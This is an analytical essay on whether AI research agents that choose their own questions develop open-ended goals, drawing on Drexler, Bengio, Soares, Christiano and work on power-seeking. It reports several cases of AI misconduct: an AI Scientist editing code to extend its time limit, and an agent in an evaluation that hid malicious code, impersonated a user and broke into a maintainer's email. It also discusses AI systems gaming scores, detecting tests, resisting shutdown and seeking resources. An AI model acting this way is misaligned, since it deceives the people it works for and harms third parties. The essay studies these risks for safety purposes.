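1. Executing a research question involves choosing sub-questions.
2. Choosing a sub-question is the same activity as choosing a research question. In both, the system compares candidates and picks one by some standard.
3. Most research questions are themselves sub-questions. The laboratory may want to know why a few cells survive because it wants to cure infections that return after treatment.
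4. Whether a system is choosing a question or executing one therefore depends only on which question we start from.

Carrying out research involves choosing sub-questions, and most research questions serve some larger purpose, but the claim that the two choices are the same activity is weak. They may look alike, but a sub-question is judged by whether its answer helps answer the research question. Children use this standard too. In a study that Genot and Gulz discuss, a pupil was researching how the universe began and how it will evolve. A classmate advised the pupil to write less about how people will change, "because that is not really the question you are researching".

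The best defence of the distinction between choosing a question and carrying it out starts from the way sub-questions depend on the question above them. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) describes a familiar view on which any reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it. On the rival view, pursuing an end is enough to give somebody a reason to take the means, which would let people create reasons just by deciding to do something. If the first view is right, there is reason to pursue a sub-question only as long as there is reason to pursue the question above it.

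The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe traced such dependence by repeatedly asking "Why?" In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, somebody is chopping nuts because they are making a salad. The AI scientist is filming cells to measure their growth, and it is measuring growth because the laboratory asked why some cells survive. The laboratory has its own reasons for asking, such as curing infections, so it can call the question a sub-question. But the system can be working on the question simply because the laboratory assigned it.

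A question is **derived** if a system pursues it only to help answer another question or complete an assignment, and **underived** if the system would pursue it even without such a reason.

### The withdrawal test

This difference suggests a test. If the system is measuring growth only to explain survival, it should stop once it has answered the survival question or the laboratory has withdrawn it. If it carries on, it may have some other reason to measure growth.

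The laboratory would have to withdraw the question without ordering the system to stop. An obedient system would stop on command whatever its reasons for pursuing the question, so stopping wouldn't reveal those reasons. The laboratory should leave the microscope and the money available and say only that nobody needs the explanation any more. It should also tell the system that it may do nothing, since a system that thinks it has to keep busy might continue just for that reason.

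Zimmer and colleagues report that their agents kept stopping to ask whether they should continue, even with many experiments left to run, until they had a written rule to finish everything that didn't need a person's input. This wasn't a withdrawal test, because the research question was still in force, but it is some evidence that those agents weren't strongly inclined to pursue sub-questions for their own sake.

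### Three difficult cases

The first difficult case is a side finding. Zimmer and colleagues gave an agent a faulty method for pruning language models, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to save memory. They told the agent to find out why the method failed, fix or replace it, and beat several existing methods. The method was supposed to choose better weights to remove, but the agent concluded that the method's mathematics was beyond repair. While investigating, it noticed that pruning cut the output of some rows of weights by more than 50% and of others by less than 10%. It then devised a correction for the remaining weights, which reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 18–50% across models of five sizes.

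Zimmer and colleagues call this serendipity, because they had asked for a better way to choose which weights to remove and got a way to repair the damage afterwards. If they had withdrawn that question but still wanted better pruned models, the correction would still have been worth pursuing. If they had lost interest in pruning altogether, an agent with only derived questions should have dropped the correction. The finding could therefore still have come from a derived question, though it served the purpose behind the assignment more than the specific task. Neither situation arose, so the agent's actual reasons remain unknown.

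An agent's follow-up question can sometimes serve as a control for the original one. In another project, Zimmer and colleagues asked whether spare memory could improve Muon, an algorithm for training neural networks. The agent found a version that used the memory and improved perplexity by about 5%. Without being asked, it also looked for a version that needed no extra memory, and found one that improved perplexity by about 4.8%. This second search could be seen as a new question, but it also helps answer the original one by showing that the extra memory contributed very little.

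A tool that a system builds for later use raises a different problem. Suppose the AI scientist writes a program that tracks single cells through its films. If it writes only what this experiment needs, the work is derived from the survival question. But it might also make the program work for other species and microscopes. If the laboratory then withdraws the survival question, the program still has a use, and a system that finishes it may be acting reasonably, since it might expect the laboratory to assign another project on bacteria next month.

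The test therefore has to remove every assignment the tool could serve, including those the system expects. If the laboratory says there will be no more projects and the system still finishes the program, the survival question can't be the reason. The system might be preparing for research nobody has requested, or it might have a habit of finishing code. A single test couldn't distinguish these explanations, but the laboratory could check whether the system also finishes programs that are useless for research.

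The hardest case is a sub-question that the system keeps pursuing after answering the question it came from. Suppose the system answers the survival question by establishing that the survivors were growing slowly. It had already begun to ask why they were growing slowly, and it continues after reporting its answer. It may think that the laboratory would want a deeper explanation, in which case the question is still derived. Or the question may have become worth pursuing in itself. Spencer (2022) notes that some desires are both instrumental and intrinsic, and a system's interest in a question could be mixed in the same way. While the survival question is open, both reasons lead to the same behaviour.

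The cause could also be a record-keeping error. Zimmer and colleagues have their agents keep a file of open questions and deferred work and reread it at the start of every session. If an entry doesn't record why somebody wanted the answer, a later session might pursue it long after the reason has gone. A laboratory could check by telling the system that the original question is closed. If the entry was merely out of date, the system should drop it.

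Sometimes a sub-question *should* continue because research has changed the main question. Holmes began by asking who stole the horse and killed its trainer, which assumes that one person did both. The dog's silence led him to suspect the trainer of taking the horse. He then had to split the original question in two, and the sub-question about the dog still helped answer one of them. Anybody who wanted the original question answered would want the two new ones answered, so the new questions are derived too. But the executor has changed the research question, a choice the assignment was supposed to leave to humans. A person who wants to keep that choice would need a checkpoint to approve the change.

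### What is left of the distinction

Assigning a question and letting the system choose one differ in degree. A laboratory can move through the four levels gradually by adding details to the assignment one at a time, and no single detail marks the point where choosing ends and execution begins. The two runs of the bacteria project still differ, because an assignment to study resistance leaves far more open than an assignment to explain why a few identical cells survive. Since the difference is one of degree, anyone comparing the two runs has to report the exact wording of both assignments. How far either wording limits what the system does afterwards is a separate question.

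Derived and underived questions differ in kind, and mixed motives complicate this only slightly. A system's independent interest in a question can vary in strength, but the system either has some or has none.

This difference doesn't depend on who chose the research question, since a system can have goals of its own in either case. If it chose to study surviving cells only because the laboratory wants an important result about resistance, it should drop the whole project when the laboratory loses interest in resistance. But letting the system choose makes it harder to notice an interest that doesn't come from the laboratory's goals. If a system likes surprising results for their own sake, it can pick a surprising question about resistance and appear to be doing what the laboratory asked. The laboratory might not find out until it cancels the project and the system keeps going.

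## The argument that choosing questions leads to open-ended goals

If a system can have goals of its own while working on an assigned question, people who think that choosing questions is the decisive step have to explain what choosing adds. Their best argument is about systems that choose one question after another:

1. A system working on a question that somebody set is finished when it has answered the question.
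2. A system that chooses one question after another needs a selection criterion that outlasts each project.
3. No single result satisfies that criterion.
4. If people did not supply the criterion, it is the system's own.
5. A system that keeps choosing its questions therefore has an open-ended goal of its own, which a system working on a set question lacks.

The argument doesn't apply to a system that chooses only once. In the second run of the bacteria project, the system could decide to ask why a few cells survive, find the answer and stop. Fujimura's system worked much like this. In each of its five final runs, it started by formulating a question and finished with a revised paper.

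Bengio and colleagues provide some support for this argument when the choices are repeated. They say that having a goal requires an "(arbitrary) choice of what to value", because a system could just as well have valued the opposite. A program trained only to give accurate probabilities that each cell in a film is alive has no goal, because the data determine the right answer. If its makers artificially give living cells twice as much weight as dead ones, it has a preference that the data don't justify. Choosing research questions also seems to need such a preference, since no data about resistance can show whether a surprising answer is worth more than a useful one. Bengio and colleagues add that a system needs a persistent state to keep track of what it values. A system that spends a year choosing questions seems to have both the preference and the state.

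### Why it matters whether the work ends

The idea that a system is safer if its work ends is central to Comprehensive AI Services, a model of advanced AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes this model as an alternative to a single all-purpose agent, with general intelligence coming from many services that each deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, so it would only waste effort by acquiring more computers or preventing people from switching it off. Drexler argues that such instrumental goals help only with goals of indefinite scope and duration.

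Bengio and colleagues are less reassured and cite arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge "no matter the initial goal". An example that Drexler heard from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990 explains part of this disagreement. A program that only tries to play the best possible game of chess has a narrow goal, but it could pursue that goal by converting every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. A task with a narrow subject is therefore bounded only if it also has a limit on time, resources or how good the result has to be.

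Drexler's model supports the claim that stopping points matter, but not the conclusion about choosing questions. In a biomedical example, Drexler responds to other researchers' worry that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give one agent the whole task. Some systems could develop techniques, others could model cells, and others could compare proposals by their technical merits and their costs and benefits to people. Humans would oversee the investments. Choosing the next question would be another service with a defined start and end.

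### When a set question is finished

A task set by a person can still have an open-ended goal. Finding out which of three genes makes a strain resistant has an obvious end, but if a hospital asks a system to keep improving its forecast of antibiotic resistance, there will always be some error left to remove. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. The forecasting system might persuade the hospital to prescribe the same antibiotic to everybody, because the results would be easier to forecast.

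Research on even an ordinary question ends only if somebody decides how certain the answer has to be. Suppose each new experiment on the surviving bacteria cuts the chance that the explanation is wrong by a factor of ten, from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. A system that needs to be 99% sure stops when that chance reaches 1%, but a system that tries to be as sure as possible about the same question never stops, because another experiment would always lower the chance further.

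A defender of the argument can reply that people can bound these tasks with a deadline, as in "Improve the forecast as much as you can by Friday." But people can bound the choice of questions too, by telling a system to choose and answer three questions and then stop.

This leaves a smaller difference between the two cases. A system given a set question has a stopping point once somebody has said what counts as a good enough answer, but a system that keeps choosing new questions has none unless somebody adds a limit. If a laboratory forgot about both systems for a year, the first would probably have finished and the second would still be working.

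### Whether the criterion has to last

A finished project may not determine the next question, in which case the system needs a separate criterion for choosing it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), about a system that does research on navigation for four-legged robots, says that a system can't derive a research direction from the metric it is optimising. The metric shows whether the last change helped, but not whether to abandon the whole approach. Without outside direction, such systems tend to make small refinements to the best version they have found so far.

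But the criterion doesn't have to last inside the system. A laboratory could start a fresh copy of a model whenever it needed a question and delete the copy afterwards, much as Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would start afresh with each query. Each copy would have no memory of plans from earlier projects, so it seems to have no lasting aim.

This objection is only partly right, because a preference can last without memory. A chess program that keeps no record of its previous games still plays to win every game. Fresh copies of one model will likewise tend to favour the same kinds of research question, because they had the same training.

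A selector that knew nothing about earlier projects would also be of little use, since it might suggest the same question every month. The laboratory would have to show it a record of past results, which would largely serve as a memory. The robot-navigation system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* carries records of unresolved hypotheses, failed explanations and earlier findings from one batch of experiments to the next. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid feeding results back in this way because it is part of how somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent.

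### Why a criterion isn't yet a goal

A system can apply a criterion such as "the most important question", which no single result satisfies, without trying to achieve anything. A dog show judge applies a standard that no winning dog satisfies once and for all, but the judge can award the prize and go home without wanting to fill the world with better dogs. A ranked list of research questions could likewise be a harmless output that a tool produces on request.

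The difference between ranking questions and having an open-ended goal can be written down. Let *c*(*q*) be the value of answering question *q* according to the criterion, and let *Q*ₜ be the list of candidates at step *t*. A system that only ranks questions chooses

$$q_t=\arg\max_{q\in Q_t} c(q)$$

which is the best question on the current list. A system with an open-ended goal acts so as to maximise

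$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,c(q_t)\right]$$

which is the expected value of all the questions it will ever answer, with later ones counting for less if γ is below 1.

The two systems can have the same criterion and still behave differently. Suppose the question about surviving cells is worth 10 points. Spending the month getting more computing power is worth nothing in itself, but would let the system answer three extra 10-point questions next year. The system that ranks questions picks the one about surviving cells, because computing power isn't on its list. The system that maximises the total chooses the computing power unless it discounts the future heavily. The argument therefore needs the extra premise that the system considers the whole series of projects when it chooses.

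Somebody could reply that a ranking tool easily becomes an agent. *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans*, a blog post, points out that this takes only a short program that repeatedly carries out a model's suggestions and reports the results to it. With such a program, a ranking tool would start work on its own top question, move to another as soon as it had an answer, and continue indefinitely. But if it picked the best question on each list without planning for later ones, it would have no reason to collect resources for the future. It would have such a reason if people told it to make as many important discoveries as possible, or if training had made it look ahead.

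### Whose criterion it is

People can supply a selection criterion in an instruction, and even a short instruction may have a large effect. In the 13 trial runs Fujimura made while developing the system, the subjects of the candidate questions and finished papers shifted a great deal when the one or two sentences that set the research area changed. These weren't controlled experiments, so other changes between the runs may have contributed. The system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* gets much more guidance, because it refers every decision about direction to a stored record of one researcher's taste. It still chooses questions without asking anybody, but most of its criterion comes from that researcher.

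Most instructions are vaguer than this. *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* gives the hypothetical example of an AI that is told to do "good physics" and produces hypotheses nobody had thought of. If the AI is only solving its user's problem, then scientists on public grants are only solving voters' problems, since voters also vaguely want the research they pay for. Yet most people would say those scientists choose their own questions. An AI scientist that has to work out what "good" means could be supplying much of the criterion itself.

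But part of a criterion can come from neither people's instructions nor any goal of the system. For example, a system might favour subjects that happen to appear early in its search results. This wouldn't give it a reason to keep studying them after the laboratory had lost interest. To call a criterion the system's own in a stronger sense, we'd need evidence that the system would pursue questions that meet it without being assigned them.

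A goal can also be open-ended when people supply all of it. Drexler imagines giving a system internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. The system might bet that share prices will fall and then crash a power grid to make the bet pay. That goal is dangerous and has no end point, but it isn't the system's own. So showing that a system's goal is open-ended doesn't show that the goal is its own, and the open-endedness may matter more for safety than whose goal it is.

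### What training may already have supplied

According to the argument, a system working on a question someone else has set lacks the open-ended goal. But the argument compares a model that chooses its own question with the same model given one, so any lasting preference the model acquired in training is present in both cases. According to Bengio and colleagues, language models typically become goal-directed in the later stages of training. In a conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio says that deceptive and self-preserving behaviour has become more common as AI has got better at reasoning and planning. If training causes this behaviour, having a person choose the question won't remove the cause.

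Drexler doubts that training produces open-ended goals by default. Researchers already train "curious" agents to seek out new experiences, and he thinks such agents can then apply what they have learned to bounded tasks. In *The Resource Frame*, a later essay, he adds that training selects for things like predicting text and following instructions, not for the system's own survival. That is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct like an animal's, but training could still accidentally reward a preference for continuing to work if persistent systems score better on long tasks.

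*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides some evidence that agents don't persist automatically. It describes the Station, a simulated scientific community in which many agents work on open-ended problems. To keep the agents exploring when they had no score to measure their progress, Du and Chung added a supervisor and regular periods of reflection, which together made the research broader and more continuous. Agents with a strong drive to discover things would presumably have needed less encouragement. But the Station's agents may just have been bad at keeping track of a long project, so this is weak evidence about what they prefer.

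A defender can make the weaker claim that choosing questions gives a system more opportunity to act on its preferences. A model that prefers surprising results can do little to pursue them while it measures bacterial growth for somebody else, but if it chooses its own questions, it can fill a whole research programme with ones likely to produce such results. This is plausible, but it means that choosing questions lets the system act on a goal it already had.

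### Ngo's comments and Drexler's restatement

The best support for the claim that a system would choose each question with the whole series in mind comes from a criticism of Drexler's model. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. He also agrees that many services can be naturally bounded and "myopic", meaning that they aim only at the current task. He is much less sure that this applies to an overseer that allocates the other services, because it would need a broad understanding of the world and would probably have to work over arbitrarily long periods to carry out complex plans.

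An AI scientist that directs a research programme has a job like the overseer's. If it judged every question by what it could find out this month, it might never build an instrument that takes two years to produce useful results. To choose questions well, it has to consider how one project helps with later ones.

Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, the dispute is over whether such a design could compete with a unified agent. Ngo is sceptical because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how separate services could share that work.

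Ngo also expects pressure to remove people from decisions. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep one and may give the AI an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

Drexler thinks the pressure to hand decisions to AI is weaker for strategic decisions than for missile defence or high-speed trading. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to compare them. This seems right for a project that lasts a year, since a laboratory loses little by taking a day to approve it. But if each project takes an hour and each approval takes a day, the system is idle for 24 hours out of every 25. As AI scientists get faster, they will spend a larger share of their time waiting if people choose every question.

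Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps the main idea but relies less on separate services for separate subjects. In it, competing AI models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, and specialised systems carry out tasks with a defined budget and authority. Finishing an assignment on time and within budget, he writes, "isn't an open-ended objective". He accepts that a system that persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, but he denies that very capable AI has to have such a goal. He would therefore not accept that choosing good questions requires one.

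### How far the agents of 2026 are bounded services

Drexler describes today's "agentic" workflows as ways of organising work on tasks, and many long-running agents fit this description fairly well. ScientistTwo tries to beat a published result on a specified benchmark. The mathematics and machine-learning agents of Zimmer and colleagues can work for more than 20 hours, but they follow a plan a researcher has approved. Even Fujimura's system, which chose its own questions, used a laptop for its computations and finished with a paper.

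They fit Drexler's account less well in how they stay within their tasks. In 2019, Drexler expected developers to make services efficient by leaving out unneeded abilities, so a good translation program would never be able to plan a route for a car. Fujimura instead used an ordinary coding agent for the whole study, and such an agent can do many things outside its assignment. Its instructions, tools and budget keep it to its task, along with whatever it learned in training about following instructions.

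Those limits don't always hold when the system can change them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the 2024 version of The AI Scientist, which had two hours to run the code for its experiments, sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making it faster. The system was working on research ideas it had generated itself, but more time would have been just as useful for an assigned question.

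Station is further from Drexler's picture, because Du and Chung deliberately encouraged its agents to keep exploring. But a simulated community can continue for a long time without any one agent having an open-ended goal. Drexler makes the same point about the global economy, which accumulates resources and improves technology without a single mind directing it.

### The version that survives

The argument works for a system that keeps choosing questions with no set end point, has a record connecting its projects, and chooses each question partly for what it will contribute to later ones. Such a system has an open-ended goal. The goal is partly the system's own if people's instructions leave important choices open and the system makes those choices according to preferences it would act on even without an assignment.

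A system with one answerable question and a clear standard for a good enough answer doesn't have an open-ended goal, unless it acquired one in training. Choosing a single question doesn't give it one either. But a person can give a system an open-ended goal without letting it choose any research questions, by assigning a task that never ends.

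## The argument that long execution is already enough

People on the other side of the dispute think that any system able to finish a long research project already has goals in the sense that matters. An argument in Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) supports them, though the post isn't about research questions. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI. He was answering people who had noticed that large language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who had expected AI agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, and that the two observations described the same fact.

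The argument has five steps:

1. A long task in the real world meets obstacles that nobody foresees.
2. A plan that covered every possible obstacle in advance would be too big to write.
3. A system that succeeds anyway must find its way back towards its target each time something goes wrong.
4. A system that reliably reaches a target despite obstacles "wants" that target, in a sense that refers only to its behaviour.
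5. A system that is good at long tasks therefore wants things.

None of the steps in the argument depends on who set the target. If the argument works, the system in the bacteria project wants to explain why a few cells survive, even if a person gave it the question.

### Why a long task needs a system that can recover

The longer a project is, the more its success depends on recovering from failures. Suppose a project has 100 steps and each has a 5% chance of going wrong. A system that can't recover from a failure finishes only 0.6% of such projects. If it can recover from nine failures out of ten, it finishes about 61%. This assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't.

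In a comment quoted in the discussion under the post, Soares uses an example from biology to explain why planning ahead can't replace recovery. The example is a written plan of everything a biologist will do, including how to follow up each possible result. If the bacteria project needs 20 experiments and each has three possible results, the plan has to cover about 3.5 billion sequences of results, only one of which will occur.

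The plan would be hard to write as well as large. A surprising result often forces a scientist to think about the subject in a new way, and the planner would have to do that thinking in advance for every surprise that might happen. A system that can think about the actual results as they arrive has much less work to do. Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan.

These steps fit some long tasks better than others. One of Soares's examples of a long task was writing a book series with lots of foreshadowing. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training language models on people's ratings, pointed out in the comments that a writer can decide what will happen, make a note of it and then put in the hints. That task is long, but not much goes wrong along the way. Another commenter accepted the argument for tasks that involve responding to surprises, but doubted that it covers design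 work. Laboratory research fits Soares's argument better than writing a novel does, because researchers run experiments to find out things they don't already know.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable performance on long tasks. It compares scores on simple tests of these abilities with results on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software problems. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-Bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Soares would expect this, but better models tend to do better on most tests, so general ability could explain the correlations. Fixing a piece of software is also a much smaller job than a research project.

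### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He makes no claim about what happens inside it. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking about its goals without knowing anything about its mechanism.

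Wanting in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the kind of obstacle. A chess program gets to checkmate whatever moves its opponent makes, so Soares counts it as wanting checkmate to some extent. A commenter objected that the program does nothing if you flip over the board, since it has no representation of the physical board. Both descriptions are accurate, because the program overcomes only the obstacles inside the game.

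This matters for AI scientists because they face obstacles in the real world, not only within a game. A system that investigates bacteria for a month will run into contaminated cultures and broken code, but also spending limits, passwords and people who say no. If it learned a general skill for getting past obstacles, it may apply that skill to all of them. Soares ends the post with this worry, writing that when people try to shut such a system down, "you're just another wrench", meaning another obstacle to its plans.

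His second claim, which he says he supports with even less argument, is that a system can be good at pursuing a target without wanting that particular target. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and an alien observer of early humans might have concluded that this was what they wanted. Then humans invented birth control. All along, they had wanted a mixture of things, such as good meals and admiring friends, that used to go together with having descendants.

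Suppose, in the same way, that training rewarded an AI scientist whenever reviewers liked its papers. It might try to explain why the cells survived because a good explanation usually pleases reviewers. The laboratory would see it working hard on the assigned question and wouldn't notice that it was trying to please reviewers until there was an easier way to do that than finding the correct explanation.

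The first claim is that the system stubbornly pursues the question it was given, and the second is that it may not be pursuing that question at all. The second would do more to show that a question set by people constrains the system little. An example of a system overcoming obstacles on its assigned task supports only the first claim, so the second needs separate support.

### Christiano's objection

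Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but thought that Soares overstated the link between wanting things and doing long tasks. His main objection concerns a system that is very good at working out which action would bring about the most of some outcome *X*. If someone changes the prompt to ask about a different outcome *Y*, the system might go on wanting *X*, or it might use the same skill to get *Y*. If it switches, people control what it wants by writing the prompt.

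In his view, arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He accused Soares of moving between two senses of "want". In the first, a system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, almost by definition. In the second, a system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures to get it. He thought most of the argument's force came from mixing up the two.

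The two senses are easier to separate in symbols. Give a system a prompt *p*, let it start from many different situations, and put obstacles between it and some outcome *X*. Let

$$W(X\mid p)$$

be the share of trials in which it brings about *X* anyway. The first sense of wanting requires only that *W*(*X* | *p*) is high when *p* asks for *X*. The second requires that it stays high for many prompts that ask for something else.

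A system could score 90% on explaining why cells survive when the laboratory asks for an explanation, and close to zero when it asks for a cheaper growth medium. That system wants the explanation only in the sense that it pursues one when asked. If it scored 90% on getting more computing power under two prompts that didn't mention computing power, the laboratory would have reason to worry.

Christiano expected a system that gets high reward across a wide variety of contexts to want reward, or something that consistently went along with reward in training. He thought this tendency would get stronger as models became more competent, but that it had little to do with the length of their tasks. If he is right, a system could acquire a persistent goal by training on thousands of short exercises and then bring it to a long project.

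Where the question comes from matters more in his objection than in Soares's argument. If the prompt determines what the system pursues, then whoever writes the prompt chooses the goal that the system stubbornly pursues. But a system that chooses its own research question still has a prompt, which may control it just as well as a specific question would.

### The model and the system built around it

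One of Soares's defenders in the comments replied that the post's title refers only to wanting, not to hidden or uncontrollable wanting. A system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but it would still want something. The defender thought people should first establish that long tasks and wanting go together, and treat whether they can see and control the wants as a separate question.

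Christiano answered that if this was all Soares meant, it would be clearer to show people some language-model agents achieving goals and say that such agents already want things. The pitch could then be that more competent agents would be frightening if they wanted something at cross-purposes with humans. The defender said he already gave almost exactly this pitch. On that reading, they have little left to disagree about, but Christiano doubted that Soares meant this. Soares had written that success at long tasks without more wanting would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise", which Christiano thought was wrong.

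Soares later co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which lists as separate points that superintelligent AI will very likely be goal-oriented and that it will very likely pursue the wrong goals.

Other replies asked whether it is the language model that wants something, or the model together with the program that carries out its answers. An observer who looked only at the model's inputs and outputs might find nothing that persists from one answer to the next, but one who looked at the model and the program together would see them keep getting back on course for weeks.

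Commenters on Christiano's side thought this distinction helped their case. They compared the model to an employee who cares only about today's work and has a manager who cares about the year. The company reaches a long-term goal that the employee doing the work never had. A laboratory could also train a model to work like this by having a person review a six-month project an hour at a time and rate how sensible each action looked. The model would then learn to take actions that look sensible to a reviewer, which would give it less reason to care about anything six months away.

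Soares's biology example is a partial reply. If nobody can write the full plan, something has to decide what to do after each result, and asking an "oracle" for one step at a time gives the oracle that job. Whether the model or the combined system is doing the steering matters little to the people who encounter it, because the combined system will try to get a microscope if it needs one.

Where the long-term goal is stored matters more to anyone who wants to change the system's course. If the goal exists only in a program that people wrote and in notes they can read, they can find and delete it. If training has put the goal into the model, deleting the notes won't remove it. One commenter who defended the safety of language-model agents said his reasoning would fail if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and most of the agents' power came from that. Another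 thought this was very likely because the gains would be so tempting.

Reviewing every hour of work also teaches the system to avoid some good research, because a reviewer who can't see why a strange-looking experiment is worthwhile will give it a low rating. It is unclear how much worse this would make the system at long projects. The commenter who proposed this kind of training admitted that it might be less competitive.

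### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Three years later, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and that neither an ordinary person nor a president could stop them. He put the chance at something like a coin flip if development goes on as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

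In 2023 Christiano did not deny that AI could be dangerous. He said that an argument for danger needs two further premises, that people can't control the AI's goals and that they can't test the AI. In 2026 he gave reasons to think that both are becoming true. This is consistent with his earlier position, so it isn't an admission that Soares had been right.

On control, he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosted the lectures, said that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which isn't the same as teaching it to help people. Models are learning to game the scoring as they get more complex. Christiano expected something close to this in 2023, when he wrote that systems would probably come to want reward or something that goes along with it. On testing, he said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they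 think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026).

The later warning therefore supplies the premises he had found missing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Christiano's picture is very close to the one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing.

One of Christiano's examples does sound like one Soares would give, though. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete an assigned challenge. "It ran into humans as an obstacle," Christiano said. According to Field, the agent hid what it had done from the code's maintainer, used a second identity to pose as a user and argue for the change, and broke into the maintainer's email.

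People had set this agent's task, and it doesn't seem to have pursued anything else. In that respect the prompt controlled the agent's goal, as Christiano's objection would suggest, but it didn't control how the agent treated somebody who was in the way. A system can pursue only the goal it was given and still be dangerous, if it gives much more weight to that goal than to honesty.

A later review of Soares's post argues, more hopefully, that an AI can want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, as many people do, and that the second want can win when they conflict. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even AIs with alien motivations can follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Both possibilities depend on what else the system cares about while carrying out the task, not on who picked it.

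### Instrumental goals

The incident is also an example of a system doing one thing because it helped with another. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is an early, influential account of such instrumental goals. Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, try to copy itself and gather resources, unless its designers took special care. It wouldn't need to value any of these for its own sake, because it can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more.

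Alexander Turner and colleagues made part of this precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. Roughly, they measured the power a state gives an agent by how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is best for most goals, and this often includes avoiding being switched off.

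A small example shows how the counting works, and where the choice of goal comes in. Suppose an AI scientist could have any of 12 goals. It can reach 3 of them directly, with the computer it already has. It can reach the other 9 only after it gets more computing power. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that it ends up with goal *i*, then the chance that its goal calls for more computing power is

$$P(\text{acquire})=\sum_{i\in\text{the 9}}p_i$$

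If somebody draws the goal evenly from all 12, the answer is 9/12, or 75%. It makes no difference whether a person or the system does the drawing. What matters is how likely each goal is to be chosen:

| How the goal is chosen | Chance that it calls for more computing power |
|---|---|
| A person draws evenly from the 12 | 75% |
| The system draws evenly from the 12 | 75% |
| People ask only for the 3 direct goals | 0% |
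| People ask only for the 9 harder goals | 100% |
| The system picks a direct goal half the time | 50% |

Who chooses the goals therefore matters only because it affects which goals are chosen. People who assign questions can exercise real control by assigning only the three direct ones, but they might not want to. A laboratory that hopes for a breakthrough may assign the questions that need the most computing power, while a system that chooses its own might pick easy ones it can finish.

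Running a series of projects affects the chance of needing more computing power more than changing who chooses the goals does. If three-quarters of the possible goals require more computing power and somebody picks a goal at random four times, the chance that at least one pick requires it is 1 − (1/4)⁴, or 99.6%. Once the system has the extra power, it may keep it for later projects, including any that don't need it.

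The theorem counts the ways of rearranging values among the outcomes, which is more general than the even draw. If the 12 outcomes all have different values, the highest value lands on one of the 9 harder outcomes in three quarters of the rearrangements. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean at least half of the rearrangements. But people train AI scientists towards particular kinds of behaviour and give them particular questions, so the share of possible goals that favour getting power isn't the probability that a real system will have such a goal. The theorem is also about ideal agents, and current systems often miss the best way of doing something.

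The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the broader idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that even when an agent's desires are random, rational choice is biased towards options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or offer more choices later. He didn't find a general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or getting resources, and concluded that the biases he did find at best weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

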